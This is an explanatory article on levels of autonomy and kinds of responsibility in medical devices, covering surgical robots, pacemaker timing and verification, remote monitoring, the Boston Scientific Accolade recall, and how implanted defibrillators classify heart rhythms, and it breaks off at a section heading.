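# Implanted devices, Mars rovers and surgical robots: who does the work and who answers for it

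## Levels of autonomy and kinds of responsibility

Cardiac pacemakers, planetary rovers and surgical robots all sense and act, but they share the work with people in different ways. A pacemaker is a battery-powered implant that keeps a slow heart beating fast enough. If it detects no heartbeat within an interval that a doctor programmed at an earlier visit, it sends a small electrical pulse into the heart, even while the patient is asleep and nobody is watching. A car-sized Mars rover takes pictures of the ground ahead, detects a rock and steers round it. Its drivers on Earth chose its destination, and they will learn about the rock when the rover's next report arrives. A surgeon operates a surgical robot by moving two hand controls at a console across the room from the patient. Two instruments inside the patient make the same movements on a smaller scale and stop when the surgeon's hands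 stop.

The pacemaker is an *active appliance*, a powered device that senses and acts under settings a person chose beforehand, with no operator (a person who commands the machine's actions) at the moment of action. The surgical machine is a *teleoperated robot*, whose operator commands its movements from a distance, whether a few metres or a continent. The rover works under *supervisory control*. A person sets goals and limits, the machine acts within them, and the person checks the results. While the machine works alone, that person is a supervisor, who can watch it (sometimes only after the fact) and can stop or correct it. An *override* is any human action that stops or replaces what the machine is doing.

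The engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed supervisory control in the 1970s for undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. An example program from their laboratory takes a nut off a bolt. The operator places the gripper on the nut once and records the position. The arm then grips, makes half a turn and pulls. If it meets more resistance than a limit the operator has set, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm moves back, lets go and repeats the turn. If it meets less, the nut is free and control returns to the operator. The operator can also interrupt the program at any point by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. The person supplies the goal, the starting position and the force limit, and the machine determines how many turns the nut needs. In a later text for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan divided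 the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The person does most of this work before the machine starts or while it is doing something else.

### Ten levels and four functions

A *level of autonomy* is a step on a scale of how much of a task the machine decides and does without a person. The best-known early scale, from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer works out the options, at level 3 it also suggests one, and at level 4 it picks an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves. At level 6 it needs no approval but tells the person in time to stop it. From level 7 upward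 the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides the person should be told. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

The lower half of the list is about who chooses and the upper half is largely about who gets told, yet the list uses a single number for both. A pacemaker that stores a record for the doctor to read at the next check-up would score near level 8, which is strange for a device with such a narrow job. In 2000, Sheridan noted with some concern that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

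*Medical electrical equipment* (2017), better known as IEC/TR 60601-4-1, gives a finer description. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, prepared this technical report with the robotics committee of the International Organization for Standardization. The report is voluntary guidance for manufacturers. It defines a machine's autonomy as the extent to which it can do its job based on what it senses and its current state, without a person stepping in. The working group had set out to say what distinguishes medical robots from other medical equipment, and had expected autonomy to be a large part of the answer. Every medical robot has some autonomy, but the group found that so do many devices that nobody would call robots. This makes robots harder to define, but it also means that the same vocabulary fits an implant and a surgical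 machine.

The degree of autonomy depends on four functions, which Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, list as generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. To generate is to work out what could be done; to select is to choose among the possibilities; to execute is to carry out the choice; to monitor is to keep track of the patient, the machine and the result. A person can do each of these, or a machine can, or they can do it together. IEC includes an automated external defibrillator among its worked examples. This is the box on the wall of a railway station or gym that a bystander uses to shock a heart out of a deadly rhythm. One reasonable way to fill in the four functions, for the two kinds on sale, is this:

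| Function | Semi-automatic model | Fully automatic model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Both: the device reads the heart rhythm, the rescuer checks that nobody is touching the patient | Both, in the same way |
| Generate | Machine: shock or no shock | Machine |
| Select | Both: the device advises a shock, the rescuer can decline to give it | Machine |
| Execute | Both: the rescuer presses the button, the device delivers the shock | Machine, after a spoken warning |

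The two models differ by one button, which matters in two rows of the table. On the ordinary public model, the rescuer can refuse a shock that the device advises but cannot order one that it does not. Neither "human in control" nor "automatic" describes that arrangement well. The IEC advises against using "automatic" for a degree of autonomy and asks writers to be careful with "autonomous", which it reserves for full autonomy.

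Experimental evidence supports considering the functions separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports simulation trials in which people and a computer divided the same four functions in various ways. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, as long as everything worked. When the automation failed, they recovered less well because they had not been doing that part of the job. Results were poorer when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Letting the computer select the option reduced workload but improved performance only slightly. These were simulated control tasks, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to a clinic. Still, the same amount of automation had different effects depending on which function was automated, which a single level of autonomy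 cannot show.

IEC warns that although airlines have often introduced more autonomy to reduce risk, in numerous cases the added autonomy was a major contributor to a fatal accident.

### Six levels for medical robots

Single-number scales are still popular, partly because they are easy to remember. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels for medical robots, from 0 to 5, after noticing that road vehicles had such a scale and medical robots did not. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, later adapted this scale for surgery alone and wrote the four functions into the definitions. The levels in the two scales therefore have nearly identical names but different definitions.

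| Level | Yang and colleagues, all medical robots | Lee and colleagues, surgical robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy: the machine follows the user's commands. Includes teleoperated robots | No robot takes part in the operation |
| 1 | Robot assistance: mechanical guidance or help while the person keeps continuous control | The surgeon controls every movement and the robot aids it. Includes teleoperation |
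| 2 | Task autonomy: the person starts a specific task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot does it | The robot performs preprogrammed actions that the surgeon selects and specifies |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy: the system proposes strategies and a person chooses or approves one | The robot proposes plans for the particular patient and carries out the one the surgeon approves |
| 4 | High autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot picks the best plan, the surgeon approves it, and the robot can finish unaided |
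| 5 | Full autonomy: a "robotic surgeon" performs the entire operation | The robot plans and performs the whole procedure without prior approval |

The da Vinci system, the most widely used surgical robot, is a teleoperated machine like the one in the opening scene. Under the 2017 definitions by Yang and colleagues, it belongs at level 0, which includes even robots that scale down the surgeon's movements, because their output still represents the motion the surgeon wanted. On the later scale by Lee and colleagues, it belongs at level 1, along with most of the surgical robots cleared for sale in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of chest surgery, explicitly places it there. The two scales differ because Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot and count the filtering of hand tremor as help with execution. The da Vinci's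 change from level 0 to level 1 between 2017 and 2024 therefore does not mean that it became more independent. Under both scales, the surgeon performs all four functions (generating, selecting, executing and monitoring), and the robot assists with the last two.

At the higher levels, the disagreement is harder to explain away. Some orthopaedic robots mill bone by themselves once a surgeon has approved a plan. Lee and colleagues put one such robot, the TSolution One, at level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, a review of operating-room technology, calls the same kind of action level 4. Level 3 seems to fit the table's definitions better, since the surgeon reviews and settles the plan, but the boundary depends on how much the software has chosen before the surgeon sees the plan, and careful readers could well disagree about that.

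Even an agreed level of autonomy would leave out a good deal about a robot. Yang and colleagues note that level 3 may mean very different things for a home-assistance robot and a surgical one. One of their examples at that level is an artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention, so the wearer is hardly approving strategies. Lee and colleagues concede that their levels do not fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure. Nagy and Haidegger try to address this by adding separate scales for the complexity of the task and of the surroundings, so that moving pegs on a training board is no longer rated the same as stopping a bleed. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, instead proposes reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend and how far the work can proceed without human input.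 It would also report who sets the goals, can override the system and remains accountable, which cannot be inferred from the other three.

### Four senses of "responsible"

*Hart on Responsibility* starts with a story about a drunken sea captain that the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to separate the meanings of "responsible". As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship. He maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts held him responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. The word has a different meaning in nearly every use, and in the captain's excuse it applies to the weather.

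*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) and *What's my role?* (2024) both adapt Hart's distinctions to automated systems and arrive at four senses:

- *Causal responsibility* belongs to whatever brought the outcome about. A storm, a drug or a machine can have it.
- *Role responsibility* consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as captain, surgeon or safety engineer.
- *Moral responsibility* is a matter of deserving blame or praise for the outcome.
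- *Legal liability* is exposure to the law's sanctions. In its narrower everyday use it is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm.

Hart also had a category for mental capacity, which *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* leaves out. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as quoted in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), adds "virtue responsibility", meaning how trustworthy a person or organisation is. The four senses matter most for accidents with machines. A machine can have causal responsibility. It can also have a role in a limited sense, since *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* allows that a system may have tasks, but it cannot have duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Blame and liability must therefore rest with people or organisations. The person or body that must answer for an outcome is called the *locus of responsibility*.

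An operation in Newcastle, in the north of England, shows how widely the four can diverge. In early 2015 Stephen Pettitt, aged 69, became the first patient in the United Kingdom to have a mitral heart valve repaired with a surgical robot, a da Vinci. The operation damaged the wall between the upper chambers of his heart, the team had to finish with open surgery, and Pettitt died of multiple organ failure. The coroner, the official who investigates such deaths, found that he died of complications of the operation and "in part, because the operation was undertaken with robotic assistance", according to BBC News' *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*.

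The causes include the movements that injured the heart and the earlier decision to use the robot. Harper's *Rise of the Robots* reports from the inquest that conventional surgery would have carried a 1–2% risk of death. The robot is one of the causes, much as the storm is in the captain's case.

Role responsibility was spread more widely. The lead surgeon had a duty to be competent with the equipment, but Penningtons' *Robotic surgery and the coroner* recounts that the surgeon had watched only four such operations and had practised on the robot without supervision. The hospital had duties too. Health Tech Digital reports the coroner's finding that there was no benchmark for training on the system. This looks like what *What's my role?* lists as an "unassigned" responsibility, a job that needed doing and that nobody had. Two proctors, experts present to guide the team, failed in their role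 by leaving partway through. Neither was registered to practise medicine in the United Kingdom, so they could not have taken over the operation. Their absence may have made no difference to the outcome, although spoken advice might still have helped.

Moral blame usually requires that a person had control over what happened and knew, or should have known, the danger. The reports suggest that the surgeon best meets both conditions. According to Eastern Eye's *Heart surgeon turned down training on pioneering robot he used in operation*, he had turned down training and told a colleague that more would be useful. The coroner described him as "running before he could walk". Whoever allowed a first operation to go ahead in those circumstances may also deserve some blame. Writers on automation also have control and knowledge in mind when they call for *meaningful human control*, the requirement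 that people understand and control a machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for what it does.

A coroner in England may not rule on legal liability. A family that sues over treatment in a public hospital normally sues the trust, the public body that runs the hospital, because an employer is liable for its staff's negligence, and the trust pays any damages. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causal responsibility as a necessary condition of legal liability. Nobody on the trust's board operated the robot, so this case fits only if the surgeon's acts count as the trust's own, which is roughly what the law assumes. The trust in Newcastle apologised and stopped the robotic programme. It also dismissed the surgeon, as Oxford Times' *Family wants lessons to be learned after death* reports, but dismissal is an employer's sanction and settles neither blame nor liability.

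### Two routes to market

Manufacturers and regulators also have role responsibilities, which begin before any patient is involved. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A device can receive *510(k) clearance* if its maker shows that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. *Premarket approval* is the stricter route for high-risk devices and requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective.

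Yang and colleagues cite a survey of device companies in which the average cost of reaching the market was about $31 million by the 510(k) route and $94 million by premarket approval. The survey's times of 10 and 54 months are not directly comparable, because the first runs from filing to clearance and the second from first contact with the FDA to the market. So far, a surgical robot's level of autonomy has not determined which route it takes. As of Lee and colleagues' review, the FDA regulated all surgical robots as moderate-risk devices, including both the da Vinci and the robots that mill bone by themselves, and had cleared 44 of the 49 robots the review found through 510(k).

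## The cardiac pacemaker: acting alone under a doctor's settings

A pacemaker's sealed metal case sits under the skin below the collarbone and holds a battery and a small computer. One or more insulated wires, called leads, run from the case through a vein into the heart. Between electrical pulses, the computer measures the voltage at the tip of each lead, which jumps by a few thousandths of a volt when the nearby muscle contracts. The computer counts a jump above a set threshold as a heartbeat (*sensing*). A sensed beat cancels the next pulse and restarts the timer (*inhibition*). If the timer runs out first, the device sends its pulse (*pacing*).

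For example, a pacemaker with one lead might be set to 60 beats a minute. It then waits 1,000 milliseconds after each beat before sending a pulse. If a natural beat arrives at 700 milliseconds, the device withholds its pulse and restarts the wait. A heart that keeps beating every 700 milliseconds, or about 86 times a minute, never receives a pulse.

Now suppose that the heart has no rhythm of its own and a damaged lead produces a burst of electrical noise every 600 milliseconds. The device counts each burst as a heartbeat, so the clock never reaches 1,000 and the patient gets no pulses. The device's record would show a steady 100 beats a minute. Doctors call this error oversensing. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch*, a Canadian hospital's review of its Accolade pacemakers, cites patients in whom combining a Boston Scientific device with another company's lead caused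 noise that suppressed pacing.

A threshold set too high causes the opposite error, in which the device misses real beats and paces on top of them. That usually does little harm, although a badly timed pulse can occasionally set off a dangerous rhythm. The doctor has to balance the two errors when choosing the threshold. For a pacemaker-dependent patient, whose heart has no adequate rhythm without the device, a missing pulse is normally worse.

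### The timing cycle with two leads

In a healthy heart, the upper chambers (atria) contract first, and the signal reaches the lower chambers (ventricles) after a short delay. In many pacemaker patients, the signal does not get through. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one lead in an atrium and one in a ventricle, and replaces the missing connection. The values here are the standard settings in a specification that Boston Scientific wrote for an older pacemaker and made public in 2007.

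| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 60 a minute (1,000 ms) | The longest wait between ventricular beats |
| Atrioventricular delay | 150 ms | The wait for a ventricular beat after an atrial one |
| Atrial refractory period | 250 ms after a ventricular beat | The device does not respond to atrial signals |
| Ventricular refractory period | 320 ms after a ventricular beat | The device does not respond to ventricular signals |
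| Upper rate | 120 a minute (500 ms) | The shortest gap before a ventricular pulse that follows an atrial beat |

A cycle starts with a ventricular beat at time zero. The refractory periods come first, so that the device does not count the electrical after-effects of that beat as a new one. If the atrium has not contracted by 850 milliseconds, the device paces it. If the ventricle has not contracted after another 150 milliseconds, the device paces that too, at 1,000. If the atrium contracts by itself at 600, the 150-millisecond delay starts then and the ventricular pulse comes at 750, which makes 80 beats a minute. The patient's own atrium therefore sets the pace whenever it is faster than the lower rate, and the device makes the ventricle follow.

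The upper rate limit keeps the ventricle from following a racing atrium. At 130 atrial beats a minute, the device delays each ventricular pulse until 500 milliseconds after the last one. The pulses fall further behind the atrial beats until one atrial beat lands in the refractory period and gets no response, and the patient misses a beat. The delay and the refractory period add up to 400 milliseconds, so above 150 atrial beats a minute, every second one lands in the refractory period and the ventricular rate drops to about 75. A fit patient running upstairs could suddenly feel weak even though every timer was working as the doctor had set it.

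### Functions that adjust themselves

Some patients' hearts do not speed up during exercise. For them, the doctor can turn on rate response, in which a motion sensor in the pacemaker's case raises the pacing rate within limits the doctor sets. Motion is an imperfect sign of effort, since a bumpy car ride shakes the sensor and pedalling an exercise bike may hardly move it. Closed-loop stimulation instead uses electrical measurements at the lead tip to estimate how strongly the heart is contracting. *Closed loop stimulation reduces the incidence of atrial high-rate episodes* reports a three-year randomised comparison with conventional rate response. Patients on closed-loop stimulation had fewer episodes of fast atrial rhythm lasting six minutes or more. Strokes, deaths and hospital stays for heart failure were rare and did not differ between the groups. Six patients had palpitations on closed-loop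 stimulation, which stopped after doctors reprogrammed their pacemakers.

A pacemaker can save battery by adjusting its output automatically. The smallest pulse that makes the heart muscle contract, called the threshold, varies over time, so the device measures it regularly, paces slightly above it, and follows any failed pulse with a stronger backup. *Automatic Capture Verification in Pacemakers (Autocapture)* reports that trials in Europe and North America found this safe, but also describes a patient whose heart stopped beating for 8 seconds. The pacemaker measured its battery drain for 10 seconds every 11.25 minutes and could not give backup pulses during the measurement. The patient's threshold happened to rise during one of these measurements. Engineers corrected the software so that it measured battery drain once a day and raised the output by a volt while doing so.

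*A Cautionary Tale on Atrial Capture Management, Biventricular Pacing, and Recurrent Asystole* describes a similar conflict. The patient had a second ventricular lead as a backup. After the first failed, an automatic test of the atrial lead caused repeated pauses in the heartbeat in the early morning, and the doctors turned the test off. In both cases, a routine check interfered with a backup when the patient needed it. Such interference is hard to foresee when engineers test each function separately.

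The best-known failure of this kind, *pacemaker-mediated tachycardia*, involves both the heart and the device. Some hearts also conduct signals backwards, from ventricle to atrium. Suppose an extra ventricular beat travels back and makes the atrium contract 300 milliseconds later. The atrial refractory period ended at 250 milliseconds, so the device senses an ordinary atrial beat and starts its 150-millisecond delay. The ventricular pulse would then be due at 450 milliseconds, but the upper rate limit delays it until 500. The paced beat also travels backwards, the atrium contracts 300 milliseconds later, and the loop repeats, keeping the heart rate at 120 beats per minute even if the patient is sitting still.

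A doctor can prevent this loop by lengthening the atrial refractory period to 350 milliseconds, but the ventricular rate then halves once the atrial rate passes 120 a minute, instead of 150. In many pacemakers, the software instead lengthens the refractory period for only one cycle, after a run of pulses at the upper rate. This breaks the loop. If the fast rate was actually due to exercise, the patient misses one beat.

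### Proving that the software keeps its timing

Timers that interact in this way are hard to test exhaustively because the number of possible beat sequences is enormous. This made the pacemaker attractive to researchers in *formal methods*, who use mathematical proof to show that a program obeys stated rules in every possible case. The Software Quality Research Laboratory at McMaster University in Canada turned Boston Scientific's public specification into an open challenge to model a pacemaker, build it and prove it correct. One response, *Pacemaker's Functional Behaviors in Event-B* (Méry and Singh, 2009), starts from a very simple model of pacing and adds details such as sensing thresholds and rate response one at a time. At each step, Méry and Singh prove that the more detailed model still obeys the rules proved for the simpler one.

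In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker* (2012), Jiang, Pajic and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania describe the device as a set of small diagrams, one for each timer, whose steps depend on clocks. They also model the heart, letting either chamber beat at any moment within a wide range, and connect it to the pacemaker. A program called a model checker then searches every sequence of events that the two can produce together. Among other rules, it checks that the ventricle never goes longer than the lower-rate interval without an event, and that the device never paces faster than the upper rate.

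During a pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, a pacemaker still obeys both rules, because 120 beats a minute is within the limits. The researchers therefore had to ask a more specific question, using a heart model that can conduct backwards. If the heart model allows any behavior, however, the checker may report a failure that no real heart could cause. The group's *Closed-loop verification of medical devices with model abstraction and refinement* (2014) starts with the loosest heart model and adds physiology whenever such a false alarm appears. The group used this method to study two kinds of pacemaker-mediated tachycardia and to verify the algorithms meant to end them. They also developed tools that turn the verified model into code.

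The models in these proofs receive events already labelled "atrial beat" or "ventricular beat", while a real device has to interpret a voltage. In the earlier example, the device would satisfy the first rule even as the patient faints, because it registers noise as a ventricular event every 600 milliseconds, well within the limit of 1,000. A model can reveal this fault only if it represents real heartbeats separately from sensed ones. The proofs also assume that the battery supplies enough power, that the doctor's settings suit the patient and that the specification describes the right behaviour. Commercial pacemakers also have far more functions than the public specification covers.

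Pacemakers sold in the United States need premarket approval from the FDA, which reviews the manufacturer's bench tests, software documentation and clinical evidence but does not require formal proof. Premarket approval also limits the lawsuits that patients can bring under state law.

### Who watches the device

Once implanted, the pacemaker generates, selects and executes every action by itself, and people share the monitoring. The physician chooses the timing settings and thresholds with a bedside computer called a programmer. The manufacturer writes the software, runs the servers that relay data from patients' homes, and advises clinics on faults. The clinic reads the data. Patients keep a transmitter plugged in near the bed, attend check-ups and report fainting or dizziness, but they cannot change the settings.

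Devices typically send their data once a day, so nobody is watching a patient's heart in real time. Sheahen, O’hagan and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, surveyed 50 clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Of the 40 that described how often they review alerts, 33 did so only on weekdays. At those clinics, an alert that arrives on Friday evening is not reviewed until Monday. The researchers found no evidence that immediate review improves outcomes, so weekday-only review may be a reasonable use of staff, who already spend about 30% of their working time on remote monitoring.

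Sheahen and colleagues describe accountability among hospitals, cardiologists and manufacturers as unclear. Only 5 of 42 clinics told them that a manufacturer's representative reviewed alerts, but industry sources say manufacturers do this for more than 40% of remotely monitored patients. If a clinic believes the company is reading the alerts and the company believes it is only helping, an alert could go unread without anyone breaking a rule.

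*Veterans health administration national cardiac device surveillance program* (Dhruva, Marunick and colleagues, 2025) describes a more definite arrangement at the American health service for military veterans. A central team of 20 nurses and technicians reads transmissions for 122 clinics. They review alerts within one business day and other transmissions within three, and the local clinic is responsible for any treatment. In 2024 the programme handled 379,111 transmissions from 68,967 patients, or roughly 75 per reader per working day. Much of this is repetition. When an irregular atrial rhythm has lasted more than a day, the team notifies the clinic up to twice and can then turn that alert off. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes a Helsinki hospital that turned off every alert it considered clinically irrelevant.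 The hospital looked for warnings that this might have hidden by checking the records of patients who had died.

The evidence that remote monitoring finds problems sooner in pacemaker patients is mixed. International experts recommend it for all cardiac implants, but they rely largely on studies of defibrillators, which also have to determine when to shock the heart. *Heart rhythm management optimisation of pacemaker recipients using remote monitoring* (Adriaansen, Seelig and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 monitored pacemaker patients with 143 unmonitored ones at a Dutch hospital. The median time to detecting a first abnormal rhythm was 2.5 years with monitoring and 2.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was small and used existing records, and the two groups differed in health and in brand of device. Monitoring also began a median of 76 days after the implant,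 when patients were still coming in for frequent check-ups.

Two larger studies that Adriaansen and colleagues discuss did find a benefit. In the randomised French SETAM trial, the first treated episode of fast atrial rhythm came 110 days sooner with monitoring. In the non-randomised RAPID study, doctors evaluated such episodes after 2 days instead of 81. The randomised trial deserves the most weight, so monitoring probably does speed up detection, but earlier detection does not necessarily mean fewer strokes or deaths. Few studies report how long it takes for someone to read an alert. Awan and Raza (2026), in *Remote Monitoring Is Only as Safe as Its Response Pathway*, ask researchers who study children's implants to publish that interval, along with the number of false alarms.

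### The Accolade recall

Boston Scientific's Accolade family includes ordinary pacemakers and models that pace both ventricles to treat heart failure. The company had distributed about 1.8 million of them worldwide by September 2025. In December 2024, it warned doctors that about 13% of the family, all built before September 2018, had an increased risk of a battery fault (Boston Scientific, 2024). Unexpected concentrations of lithium salts could raise the battery's internal resistance late in its life. The company traced these concentrations to how some of its factory workers had processed the battery's cathode.

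A battery with high internal resistance can run a pacemaker's ordinary functions, but its voltage drops when the device draws a lot of power at once. The wireless link to the programmer or the bedside transmitter draws the most. If the voltage falls too low, the pacemaker's computer resets. After three resets within 48 hours, the pacemaker switches permanently to Safety Mode. This is a *fallback mode*, a simple, limited behaviour for when a device detects a fault in itself. About 70% of the switches to Safety Mode in Boston Scientific's first count happened in clinics, while staff were checking the device with a programmer.

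Safety Mode keeps pacing, but under settings that no doctor can change:

| Fixed setting | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Paces only the ventricles, at 72.5 a minute | The atria and ventricles lose their coordination, and heart failure may worsen |
| Senses between the lead tip and the metal case | Signals from the chest muscles reach the device |
| Adjusts its sensing threshold to as little as 0.25 thousandths of a volt | The device may count those signals as heartbeats |
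| Sends strong pulses (5 volts for 1 millisecond) | Chest muscles or the diaphragm may twitch, and the battery drains faster |

The two sensing settings are dangerous in combination. Sensing between the lead tip and the case spans some 100 to 150 millimetres, while two electrodes at the end of the lead can be about 8 millimetres apart (Salukhe, Wright and colleagues, 2008, *A Fortuitous Syncope*). The wider gap picks up far more signals from other muscles. At 72.5 beats a minute the device waits about 828 milliseconds before pacing, so muscle signals every 600 milliseconds would stop it from pacing, just as the lead noise did in the earlier example. Safety Mode is designed to pace at a fixed rate when it detects noise, but the reported pauses show that this does not always work.

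In 2021 Boston Scientific had announced that an older family, Ingenio, could also enter Safety Mode because of high battery resistance. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces recall of 48,000 Boston Scientific pacemakers, CRT-Ps* quotes the FDA's warning at the time that muscle contractions could stop the pacing. According to company figures later relayed by the Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, 8% of the affected devices had the fault at nine years and 49% at eleven.

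Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, searched ten years of reports to the FDA for harm involving Safety Mode and the equivalent modes of two competitors, Abbott and Medtronic. Safety Mode accounted for 537 of 648 major events, such as fainting, falls and cardiac arrest. That count does not prove the design is worse, because a battery fault was putting unusually many Boston Scientific devices into Safety Mode. The event descriptions are stronger evidence. Reports mentioned oversensing or withheld pacing in 204 of the 354 fainting episodes in Safety Mode, and in none of the 71 in the competitors' modes. A fallback mode can evidently be much less prone to this error.

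Boston Scientific first advised doctors to identify patients whom Safety Mode could harm and to replace their pacemakers once four years or less of battery life remained. Other patients could keep theirs unless the device entered Safety Mode. The company also advised clinics to consider having at-risk patients lie down during check-ups, with resuscitation equipment nearby. Identifying these patients was not straightforward. Someone with no heart rhythm of their own is clearly at risk, but the company later cautioned that having patients tense their muscles does not reliably predict whose pacing would stop.

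Days later, in *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), the FDA told patients to ask about remote monitoring, since only monitoring or an office visit would reveal that a pacemaker had entered Safety Mode. It advised against replacing every device as a precaution and began examining whether the rest of the device family was at risk. In February 2025 it put the recall in its most serious class. The FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* listed 832 injuries and two deaths at that point.

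The rest of the pacemaker family was also at risk, though much less so. By September 2025, Boston Scientific had counted 1,360 switches to Safety Mode from this fault, of which 291, about a fifth, were in devices outside the original group. Its *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2025) also cites a study of American veterans by Caughron and colleagues. In that study, 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode had a major complication, a category that ranges from near-fainting to death.

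The first software update, released in August 2025, made the pacemaker test its battery every day with very short bursts of radio power. If the battery's resistance was rising, the device sent an alert, and if it rose further, the device turned off its own wireless link so that the link could not cause resets. With this protection available, Boston Scientific stopped recommending early replacement for at-risk patients. Turning off the link protects pacing but ends remote supervision, because the pacemaker can no longer report to the clinic and staff have to hold a wand over the patient's chest to read it.

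Within weeks, the company found two faults in the update. The pacemaker still turned on its radio automatically to look for the bedside transmitter, and doing so could trigger Safety Mode. A nearby magnet could also disturb the daily test and cause a healthy device to turn off its link. According to Boston Scientific, the monitoring system might then report to the clinic that the pacemaker had been due for replacement since a date such as 1 January 2000.

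In March 2026 the company released a second update for every Accolade device. Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* reports that the recall covers more than 1.4 million devices. The FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, from May 2026, confirms that the update resolves both faults and lists four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries reported by 18 March. The injury figure probably includes many operations to replace a pacemaker early, which Boston Scientific calls the most common outcome of the fault, so it doesn't show how many people collapsed.

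The factory workers' technique helped cause these injuries, but the company had a duty to control how its batteries were made, and it chose the Safety Mode settings. Both updates are meant to keep pacemakers out of Safety Mode, but neither notice announces a safer version of the mode itself.

In 2026, reading the device with a wand can still trigger Safety Mode in pacemaker-dependent patients who are not on remote monitoring and have certain models with three years or less of battery life. The battery test may also be too sensitive and lead to unnecessary replacements, so Boston Scientific is working on another update. If a remotely monitored pacemaker turns off its wireless link because of the battery, the clinic no longer receives an alert that monitoring has stopped. The FDA says the patient's name instead appears after 14 days on a web page headed "Patient Not Monitored", where someone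 at the clinic has to notice it.

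## Defibrillators and adaptive brain stimulators: implants that decide when to treat

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is slightly larger than a pacemaker and usually paces the heart as well. Its main job is to detect dangerously fast heart rhythms. In ventricular fibrillation, the lower chambers quiver without pumping blood, and the patient faints within seconds and dies within minutes. In ventricular tachycardia, the lower chambers beat regularly but too fast, which may be just as deadly or may stop by itself. An electric shock can end either rhythm. A needless shock is painful and can injure the heart, so the device must distinguish dangerous rhythms from harmless ones.

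In *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026) of the FDA lists implants that detect and correct abnormal rhythms as examples of autonomous devices, and warns that such devices may carry out an error before the user can interrupt. An implanted defibrillator has no button, so the patient can't prevent a shock by declining to press it, as a bystander with a semi-automatic defibrillator can.

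### How a defibrillator classifies a rhythm

The defibrillator measures the interval between one ventricular beat and the next. A minute has 60,000 milliseconds, so at a threshold of 200 beats a minute, any interval shorter than 60,000 ÷ 200 = 300 milliseconds counts as fast. At 170 beats a minute, the limit is about 353 milliseconds.

A single extra beat can produce one short interval, so the device waits for more. A common rule requires 18 of the last 24 intervals to be short, and a slower one requires 30 of the last 40. At 200 beats a minute, 18 intervals take 5.4 seconds and 30 take 9 seconds.

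Doctors usually divide fast heart rates into zones with different treatments. In a slower zone, the device may first try *antitachycardia pacing*, a short burst of pulses slightly faster than the arrhythmia. The burst can interrupt the electrical circuit that sustains the arrhythmia, and patients often feel little or nothing. In the fastest zone, the device moves quickly to a shock.

A heart can also race for harmless reasons, such as exercise, or because of an arrhythmia in the upper chambers, which a shock to the ventricles is rarely the right way to treat. The device therefore applies further tests, mostly in the slower zones:

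| Test | Points to a ventricular arrhythmia | Points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The rate jumps suddenly | The rate climbs gradually, as in exercise |
| Regularity | The intervals are nearly equal | The intervals vary, as in atrial fibrillation |
| Shape of the signal | It differs from the patient's normal beat | It matches the normal beat |
| Upper and lower chambers (needs an atrial lead) | The ventricles beat faster than the atria | The atria beat as fast or faster |

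Each test has exceptions. Ventricular tachycardia can begin during exercise, for example, when the rate is already high.

The battery cannot supply the energy for a shock directly, so when the device selects a shock, it first charges a capacitor to several hundred volts, which takes some seconds. It normally checks the rhythm again and cancels the shock if the arrhythmia has stopped. Otherwise it discharges the capacitor through the heart, checks the result, and repeats the shock if necessary.

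Two patients can both have a heart rate of 185 beats a minute, one because she is running for a bus and the other because he is in ventricular tachycardia. With the threshold at 170, the device classes both rhythms as fast, and the runner depends on its further tests to avoid a shock. With the threshold at 200, the runner avoids a shock, but the device does not treat the other patient's tachycardia. A longer waiting time involves a similar trade-off, since it allows brief arrhythmias to end by themselves but delays treatment for those that continue.

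### MADIT-RIT and the choice of settings

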